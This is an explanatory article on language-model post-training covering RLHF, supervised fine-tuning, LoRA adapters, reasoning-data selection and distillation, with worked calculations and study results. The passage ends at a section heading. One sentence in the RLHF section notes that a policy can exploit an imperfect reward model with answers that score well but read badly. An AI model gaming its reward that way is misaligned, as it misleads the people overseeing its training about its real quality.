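# Supervised fine-tuning, distillation and direct preference optimisation (DPO, ORPO, KTO, SimPO)

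## The concepts needed: probabilities, preferences and the reward-model pipeline

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the web. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, a phase called post-training. The main methods include supervised fine-tuning, distillation and direct preference optimisation (DPO). In supervised fine-tuning the model learns from example answers, in distillation it learns from a stronger model, and in DPO it learns from pairs of answers in which the better one is labelled. All three change the probabilities that the model gives to text.

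### Tokens, responses and log-probabilities

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. To produce a response, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, calls such a distribution a policy.

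The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each of them conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Take a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product is 0.1. Over hundreds of tokens such products become too small to compute with, so practitioners add logarithms instead, as Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, do when they set out the training objective:

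$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi$ the policy. The log-probability of the response is the sum over its three tokens, −0.693 − 1.386 − 0.223 = −2.303. Its negative, 2.303, is the loss, which training minimises. The token with probability 0.25 accounts for 60 per cent of the loss, because an unlikely token adds far more to it than a likely one.

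A response's log-probability also depends on its length. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-probability of −22.3, although no single token is improbable. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower log-probabilities whatever their quality, so some preference methods divide by length.

### Why a pretrained model answers badly

Pretraining trains a model to predict web text, where a question is often followed by something other than its answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may well continue by asking the same question about Germany and then Italy, because lists of questions are common. Lambert also gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a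 large model from Meta. The output began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full post-training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

The fault lies in the pretraining objective, so a bigger model would still have it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks, helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception held by half of all people. A faithful imitator of human text should repeat it in about half of its answers, whereas a useful model needs to learn about the misconception without asserting it. A further step after pretraining has to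 select the behaviour people want from the much wider range the model can produce.

### KL divergence in two directions

Most post-training methods need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another: a student model from its teacher, or a policy from the version it started as. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

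It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result. Suppose a teacher gives three possible next tokens the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a student gives them (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The forward KL puts the teacher first:

0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.3) = 0.659 − 0.153 − 0.110 = 0.396

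The reverse KL puts the student first:

0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.3) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.1) = −0.220 + 0.255 + 0.330 = 0.365

The difference comes from the weights in front of the logarithms. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so its largest term comes from the first token, where the teacher's probability is high and the student's is too low. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so its largest term comes from the third token, where the student's probability is three times the teacher's. Forward KL therefore penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens the teacher is likely to produce, while reverse KL penalises it for giving high probability to tokens the teacher is unlikely to produce.

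The choice makes little difference when the numbers are this close, but it matters more when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) to two good tokens and a bad one. One student assigns 1/3 to each token, and another assigns (0.96, 0.02, 0.02).

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even: (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.321 | 0.681 |
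| Committed: (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) | 1.238 | 0.582 |

Forward KL is lower for the even student, which gives probability to the bad token, while reverse KL is lower for the committed student, which has lost a good option. Researchers call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects which text the training needs. At a single token position, one can compute either direction from the two distributions. Over whole responses, the sum has far too many terms, so one has to estimate it from samples, and the natural choice is to draw them from the distribution written first. Forward KL therefore calls for text from the teacher, and reverse KL for text from the student. Lambert shows that supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising a forward KL from the distribution of the training data to the model.

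### The Bradley-Terry model of preferences

Writing example answers takes a lot of work, and for many prompts people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Their choice gives a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training on these pairs requires an assumption about how the labels arise.

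The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and it makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.731, and a lead of two points gives 0.881. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

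This is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B 73.1 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88.1 per cent of the time. It cannot represent a cycle in which they prefer C to A instead. It also treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared score. Such disagreement is common. Among the roughly 40 contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired to compare answers, any two agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well, and most preference methods still build on it.

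### The pipeline: fine-tune, fit a reward, optimise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces into a training procedure. Its standard form dates from 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT with the same methods, slightly changing how it collected the data. The procedure has three stages.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** Contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to raise their probability. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
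2. **Reward modelling.** Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team then trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** On about 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, the SFT model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy towards higher scores.

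The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a small output layer that produces the score in place of the token probabilities. Its loss follows directly from Bradley-Terry. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.313 if the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, 0.693 if the two tie, and 1.313 if the rejected response scores one point higher. The resulting reward model predicts preferences imperfectly. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on preferences from some of their contractors predicted those contractors' preferences 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of contractors outside the training group 69.6 per cent.

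An imperfect judge is dangerous to optimise against, since a policy can reach responses that score well and read badly. The third stage therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response with a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability of −20 under the policy but −25 under the reference model has a penalty of 0.5 and a net reward of 1.5. A response with a reward of 1.8 whose probability has not changed has no penalty, so its net reward is higher. The policy is the first argument of the KL term, so this is a reverse KL, which penalises the policy for producing text that the reference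 model would hardly ever write. Rafailov and colleagues write that the term keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

InstructGPT provided strong evidence for the procedure. Contractors preferred outputs from its 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3's in 85 per cent of comparisons, a figure known as a win rate. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Developers have since changed the recipe considerably. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In several recipes from 2026, developers train separate specialist models and then distil them into one.

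### What PPO does, and the four networks it needs

Drawing a token is a discrete step, so one cannot differentiate the reward directly with respect to the policy's parameters. PPO works from samples instead. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm deducts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward received minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

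"Proximal" refers to a cap on each update. PPO computes the ratio between a token's current probability and its probability when the response was sampled, and stops rewarding changes that push this ratio outside a band around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2. For a token sampled at probability 0.25, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 0.30 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.20 if it is negative.

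PPO-based RLHF thus keeps four networks in memory:

- the policy, which training updates;
- the value model, which training also updates;
- the reward model, which stays frozen;
- the reference model, which stays frozen too.

All four are usually large language models. InstructGPT used a reward model of six billion parameters even for its largest policy, and its value model started as a copy of the reward model. The cap and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both compare the policy with an older version of itself. The cap uses the version that wrote the latest batch of responses, which changes throughout training, while the penalty uses the reference model, which stays fixed. Xiao and Zhu use one symbol for both versions, whereas Lambert distinguishes them. Newer algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) have no value model and instead compare each response with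 others to the same prompt.

### On-policy and off-policy, offline and online

Training is on-policy when it uses text written by the current model, and off-policy when the text comes from a human, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. SFT on human answers is off-policy. PPO is close to on-policy because it typically takes one to four update steps on each batch before sampling a new one. Lambert notes that writers on preference training often use "on-policy" more loosely, for any data the model wrote before preference training began.

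Offline training uses a dataset fixed beforehand, while online training adds new responses along the way. This distinction often coincides with the one between off-policy and on-policy data, but not always. Preference pairs sampled once from the SFT model are offline data, but they are on-policy for the first update and become more off-policy as the model changes. If a stronger model keeps supplying new answers during training, the data are online and still off-policy.

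RLHF itself combines new and old data. In the third stage of InstructGPT, the policy generated new responses at every step, but the human judgements behind the reward model were mostly older. Ouyang and colleagues explain that one can repeat the last two stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy each time. But most of their comparisons came from the SFT models, so the reward model had to generalise to whatever the policy wrote later.

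### Five claims about what a model needs

RLHF works, but it requires human comparisons, four networks and a delicate optimisation. Each alternative is based on a claim that some of this is unnecessary or misdirected. For supervised fine-tuning, the claim is that a pretrained model needs only good answers to imitate. For distillation, it is that a stronger model is the best source of those answers, and that its token probabilities give the student more information than its text alone. In on-policy distillation, the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, because the student makes mistakes the teacher would never make. DPO and its relatives learn directly from preference pairs, on the claim that the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward model. Defenders of the full pipeline reply that a separate reward model is worth having because it can score answers that nobody had written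 when the preference data were collected.

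## The case for supervised fine-tuning on good examples

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining but trains on prompts with good answers instead of web pages. Its defenders argue that a strong pretrained model already has the knowledge, and the examples only have to bring it out.

### One example, step by step

A training example might pair the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the answer "Paris." A program first puts both into a template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The end marker matters because the model has to learn when to stop. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) added a new token for this purpose, since pretraining might have given the existing end-of-text token other meanings.

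The network then reads the whole sequence in one pass and computes, at every position, a distribution over the next token. It bases each prediction on the example's text rather than its own output, which is called teacher forcing. The program discards the predictions at prompt positions, which is called prompt masking. The model still uses the prompt as context for the answer, but isn't trained to write prompts. The mask can exclude most of the sequence from the loss. In one part of LIMA's training set, the prompts average 236 tokens and the answers 92, so without a mask 72 per cent of the loss terms would come from the prompts.

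What remains is the average cross-entropy over the set $T$ of response positions, which Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, write with its gradient:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log \pi(y_t))}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a) - \mathbf{1}[a = y_t]$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of token $a$ before the softmax. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the score of the example's token by an amount proportional to $1 - \pi(y_t)$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The table shows one step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, for the earlier toy vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

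| Token in the example | Probability before | Change in its score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | +0.335 | 0.772 |
| Third | 0.090 | +0.910 | 0.295 |

The unlikely token gets almost three times the push. In a real model, backpropagation carries these pushes back to the weights, and an optimiser averages them over a batch of examples before taking a small step. During SFT, the model therefore changes little in response to tokens it already predicts, but it learns an unfamiliar format quickly, and errors in the data just as quickly.

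### Preparing data for a domain

The same procedure adapts a model to medicine, law or the business of one firm, but a developer first has to decide whether the model lacks knowledge or only the right behaviour. Continued pretraining on raw text, such as a statute book, uses no chat template or loss mask, and the model learns to continue statutes. SFT on legal questions and answers trains it to apply the law to a question. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, separates the two stages this way and tests them on the company's internal documents, which no pretrained model could have seen.

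Training Qwen3-8B, a chat model from Alibaba, on the documents alone raised its accuracy on questions about them from 18 to 43 per cent, but lowered its score on a test of instruction following from 85 to 45. With a mix of 70 per cent documents and 30 per cent chat data, accuracy was 36 per cent and the instruction-following score was 79. The chat data consisted of prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset with Qwen3-8B's own answers, which preserved its chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. No mix fully preserved the original instruction-following score, a problem covered in the later section on forgetting.

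Developers usually start with crude filters when choosing question-and-answer examples. For the reasoning data behind Mistral's small models, *Ministral 3* (2026) reports removing examples with bad formatting, heavy repetition or unwanted switches of language. Developers then look for difficult and varied examples, often by having a strong model grade them. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, propose a more efficient method. They perturb the pretrained model's weights at random and measure its loss on the first 100 tokens of each worked solution, where a high loss indicates a hard problem. Examples with similar loss patterns over the first 1,000 tokens update the model in similar ways, so a varied set needs few of each kind. On medical and mathematical data the method beat earlier ones by at most 1.7 per cent, but it was 91 per cent more token-efficient.

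### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning changes every weight and has to store gradients and optimiser data for each of them. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, also from 2025, this usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

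A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 131,072 entries, or 0.8 per cent as many. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. Each pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning, because it doesn't compute a gradient for $W$. One server can also hold a single base model and many adapters for different customers.

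Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, searching for the best learning rate in each case. LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In some settings it also fell behind when batches were large, regardless of rank. LoRA did worse when the adapters covered only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.24 billion in the multilayer perceptrons, the layers that hold most of a model's weights. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate puts one of them at a disadvantage.

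A rough calculation shows when an adapter runs out of capacity. A network can store about two bits per parameter, and training text contains about one bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has three million parameters, enough for six million tokens, and LIMA's training set has 750,000. A set of a million reasoning examples with 10,000 tokens each contains about ten billion bits, while a rank-256 adapter for the same model can store 1.4 billion. This overstates the need, since it counts the bits needed to memorise the data word for word, but experiments fit the general pattern. Thinking Machines found that a rank-32 adapter was 13 per cent behind full fine-tuning on a mathematics test after SFT on 400,000 reasoning prompts. Baseten, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples in its own tests.

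Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when they reach equal loss.

### The argument for a thousand examples

LIMA (2023) is the classic statement of this claim. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers all had a similar style. They kept a version of the model from between the 5th and 10th passes over the data, after only about 160 to 310 updates with 32 examples per batch.

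Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then the strongest model, and in 65 per cent of those with an OpenAI model trained by RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. They called this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis.

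Preference tests may overstate the support for this hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's data with one trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-trained model was far more accurate on school mathematics, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, many of which were wrong. LIMA's win rates are therefore better evidence about style than about ability.

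Work on reasoning since then has avoided this weakness by using problems with checkable answers. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had a Google reasoning model write a solution to each. They removed faulty items and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors. The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems for strong secondary-school students, rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. It reached 56.7 per cent when the software kept the model from ending its reasoning and appended "Wait" to make it continue.

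The comparisons between datasets carry more of the argument than the headline score:

| Training data | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity alone | 26.7 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 |

Training on the full set took 394 GPU hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved one more problem. Because the test had only 30 problems, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in score runs from −13 to +20 points, so the extra data could still have a sizeable benefit.

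Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) went further in *LIMO*, cutting tens of millions of candidate problems to 817. Training the same base model on these examples raised its score on the same contest from 16.5 to 57.1 per cent. The starting scores differ, probably because Ye and colleagues averaged 16 sampled attempts per problem. Training on 114,000 examples from an early OpenThoughts dataset gave 50.2 per cent, and training on 100,000 from the NuminaMath collection gave 6.5 per cent, lower than before fine-tuning.

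Their most informative experiment used an older base model, Qwen1.5, with the same architecture and number of parameters but much less mathematics in its pretraining. After training on the same 817 examples, this model scored 10.0. That result is expected if the examples draw out existing ability, and it also shows the limit of the method, since a small dataset cannot replace missing pretraining.

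### Why scores keep rising with more data

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build reasoning data, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on up to 1.2 million examples. Their data outperformed the s1 and LIMO approach on the same base model, and most scores were still rising at the largest dataset sizes.

| Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
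|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| 100,000 | 54.3 | 41.0 | 89.0 | 51.0 |
| 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.3 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

Scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, were close to their ceiling by 100,000 examples. After that, scores on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose little, but scores on the harder contests kept improving. Similarly, in Muennighoff and colleagues' own table, a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained by SFT on 800,000 examples scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, well above s1.

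The way scores rise with more data explains much of the disagreement. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts and reached 60 per cent on AIME 2024. Past the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts the gains were log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. By extrapolation, reaching 70 per cent would take about two million prompts. A thousand examples can therefore produce a large first gain, but further gains require far more data. Model size may also matter, since s1 and LIMO used models four times as large as the one in OpenThoughts.

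The number of examples is also easily confused with the amount of training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates fixed and found that many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples beat fewer passes over a larger one. Why memorising the examples helps on new problems remains an open question. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), favours quality over quantity, citing some work in which fewer than 1,000 examples were enough and some in which more data made results worse.

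But the quality of the examples depends more on the questions than on whether the answers are correct. Guha and colleagues' model averaged 41.3 when trained on programming questions from their two best sources and 36.4 when trained on the same number from sixteen. Filtering out doubtful answers did not significantly improve the scores. The s1 model learned from its final dataset even though a grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the solutions correct. The source of the answers also matters, as the next section explains. Training on s1's questions produced a score of 26.7 on AIME 2025 with solutions from Google's model and 60.0 with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

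### What the loss leaves out

SFT shows a model what to write but never marks anything as a mistake. It lowers the scores of alternative tokens based only on their probability, so if a factual error and a synonym are equally likely, it lowers both scores equally. In an experiment that motivated ORPO, a later preference loss, SFT on preferred responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones.

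Defenders reply that a developer can put part of the missing signal into the data. In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a program or a reward model checks them, and the developer continues SFT on those that pass. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early version, STaR (2022), which kept the step-by-step solutions that ended in the right answer. If a model solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, it trains only on those three. Because probabilities sum to one, making the correct solutions more likely takes probability away from the seven failures.

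The improvement depends on checking the samples. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, its instruction following got worse. Even with a check, a problem that the model never solves yields no examples, and training on a correct answer reached through a faulty step reinforces that step. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) adds that training without negative examples favours a policy close to the distribution that produced the samples. Progress soon requires a new round of sampling, which makes the method less simple than ordinary SFT.

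### Changing the weight of each token

Other work keeps the examples but changes the loss. A token in an example can be unlikely because it contains something new, or because the model gives high probability to a different wording that is just as good. Li and colleagues point out that SFT makes its strongest corrections in both cases, and that in the second it can overwrite useful knowledge.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace the problem to a hidden reward. They rewrite the SFT gradient as if the model had sampled the responses itself. A sample then earns a reward of 1 if it matches the example and 0 otherwise, multiplied by $1/\pi$. At a probability of 0.5 this factor is 2, and at 0.01 it is 100. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability:

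$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t} \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]\, \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol sg means that the program treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient. The upward push on the example's token changes from $1-\pi$ to $\pi(1-\pi)$:

| Probability of the token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
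| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.100 | 0.090 |

With DFT, a model learns most from tokens to which it already assigns substantial probability. After training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks with DFT and 23.6 per cent with SFT, up from 21.3 per cent before training. Llama 3.1 8B reached 11.0 per cent with DFT and 6.3 per cent with SFT.

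These gains call for some caution because training on NuminaMath lowered the base model's score in LIMO, so DFT may have won largely by giving poor data little weight. The table also shows that DFT gives a token with probability 0.01 a hundredth of its former weight, which makes it a poor choice for teaching unfamiliar facts or formats.

Later methods aim to separate useful surprises from harmful ones. *PriFT* (2026) divides them into rules that favour tokens that already have a high probability under the model, as DFT does, and rules that use entropy, the spread of the model's whole prediction. EAFT, for example, gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain, so the model keeps its preference where it is confident. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a rule that weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability under a reference model,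 limited to between 0.2 and 1.8. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) ties the reweighting to the base model to keep training stable.

Rules that only scale a token's loss up or down cannot reverse the direction of its update. Li and colleagues therefore make their correction after SFT. They freeze a trained LoRA adapter and add small gates that multiply its contribution at each module and token by a number that can be negative. They then train the gates, without further labels, to make the model's predictions more certain. On three Qwen models, this beat DFT by 1.9 to 6.1 points in mathematics. The method depends on the model already favouring the right token, and if the model favours a wrong one, the training makes it more certain of the error.

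## The case for distillation: learning from a stronger model's answers

SFT needs good answers, and a stronger model can often write better ones than people do, in any quantity. The case for distillation is strongest for reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. A teacher model writes these steps down. It also provides a probability for every token it might have written instead, which no human author can do.

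### Soft targets and temperature

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the term distillation for compressing large image and speech classifiers into small ones. The label on a picture of a handwritten 2 records only that it is a 2. A trained network might also give the picture a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and the reverse for another 2. The ratios between these probabilities indicate which digits resemble each other. Hinton and colleagues called the full set of probabilities soft targets and trained the small network, or student, to match them.

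Probabilities this small hardly affect the loss. They therefore divided every score $z_i$ by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, for teacher and student alike:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

For the toy vocabulary with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a higher temperature flattens the distribution but keeps its order:

| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
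| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| 4 | 0.419 | 0.326 | 0.254 |

At a temperature of 20, the one-in-a-million 3 has about half the probability of the 2, and the one-in-a-billion 7 about a third. The gradient from soft targets shrinks with the square of the temperature, so developers multiply the soft-target loss by $\tau^2$ when they combine it with the ordinary loss on the true labels. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

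In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its resulting bias against 3s, it misread only 14 of the 1,010 in the test set.

Language models seem to need no softening. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, tried temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2 for translation and got the best results at 1, as did Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, for pretraining. A likely reason is that several next words are often plausible anyway. At this temperature the loss at one token position is the cross-entropy between teacher $q$ and student $\pi$, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation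 for Large Language Models*, split into two parts:

$$-\sum_a q(a)\log \pi(a) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures the teacher's uncertainty. For the teacher (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and student (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) from the background section, the cross-entropy is 1.294, the sum of an entropy of 0.898 and a forward KL of 0.396. Training the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so it can lower the cross-entropy only by reducing the forward KL.

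### Training on text the teacher wrote

In the other form of distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student learns from them by ordinary SFT. Each sampled token is only one draw from the teacher's distribution over the whole vocabulary, but over many samples the average update is the same as when training on the full distribution. The table shows how each token the teacher might draw changes the student's three scores.

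| Token drawn | Teacher's probability | Student's loss | Push on the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1.609 | +0.8, −0.5, −0.3 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.693 | −0.2, +0.5, −0.3 |
| Third | 0.1 | 1.204 | −0.2, −0.5, +0.7 |
| Weighted average | | 1.294 | +0.4, −0.2, −0.2 |

The average loss is again 1.294, and the average push is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, as with soft targets. Thinking Machines likewise calls sampled text an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. But sampled text is noisier than soft targets. One time in ten the teacher draws the third token, and SFT then raises a score that is already too high. Soft targets avoid this by averaging over all possible draws at once.

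The equivalence holds only if the developer samples at a temperature of 1 and keeps every response. If the developer keeps only the best responses, the target becomes a filtered version of the teacher's output distribution, which may be better than the original.

Often only the teacher's text is available, because companies that sell access to a model usually don't reveal its full token probabilities. Even with an open model, matching probabilities directly requires a shared vocabulary. A Llama student and a DeepSeek teacher divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities don't correspond one to one, but the student can still train on the teacher's text. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for translation, gives the usual names for the two forms: "soft" or "word-level" for matching probabilities, and "hard" or "sequence-level" for training on text.

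Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation in 2016. They trained a large translation model, used it to retranslate the training set, and trained a smaller model on the large model's translations instead of the human ones. For each sentence they kept the most probable translation found by beam search, which extends several candidates in parallel. The next table gives English-to-German scores on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, when each model picks the most likely word at every step.

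| Model | Parameters | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 221 million | 17.7 |
| Student, human translations only | 84 million | 14.7 |
| Student, also matching the teacher's word probabilities | 84 million | 15.4 |
| Student, teacher's translations | 84 million | 18.9 |

The student trained on the teacher's translations beat the teacher when the teacher decoded without beam search, but the teacher reached 19.5 with it. A single translation is a crude substitute for the teacher's whole distribution, since even the most likely one accounted for only 1.3 per cent of the probability. Kim and Rush suggest that this helps a small student, which can model the region around the teacher's best answer instead of using its parameters to model every possible translation. The student gave its most likely translation 16.9 per cent of the probability, compared with 0.9 per cent without distillation. It also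 became much worse at predicting the human translations word by word, so a student can write better text even as its loss on human text rises.

### From prompts to a reasoning model

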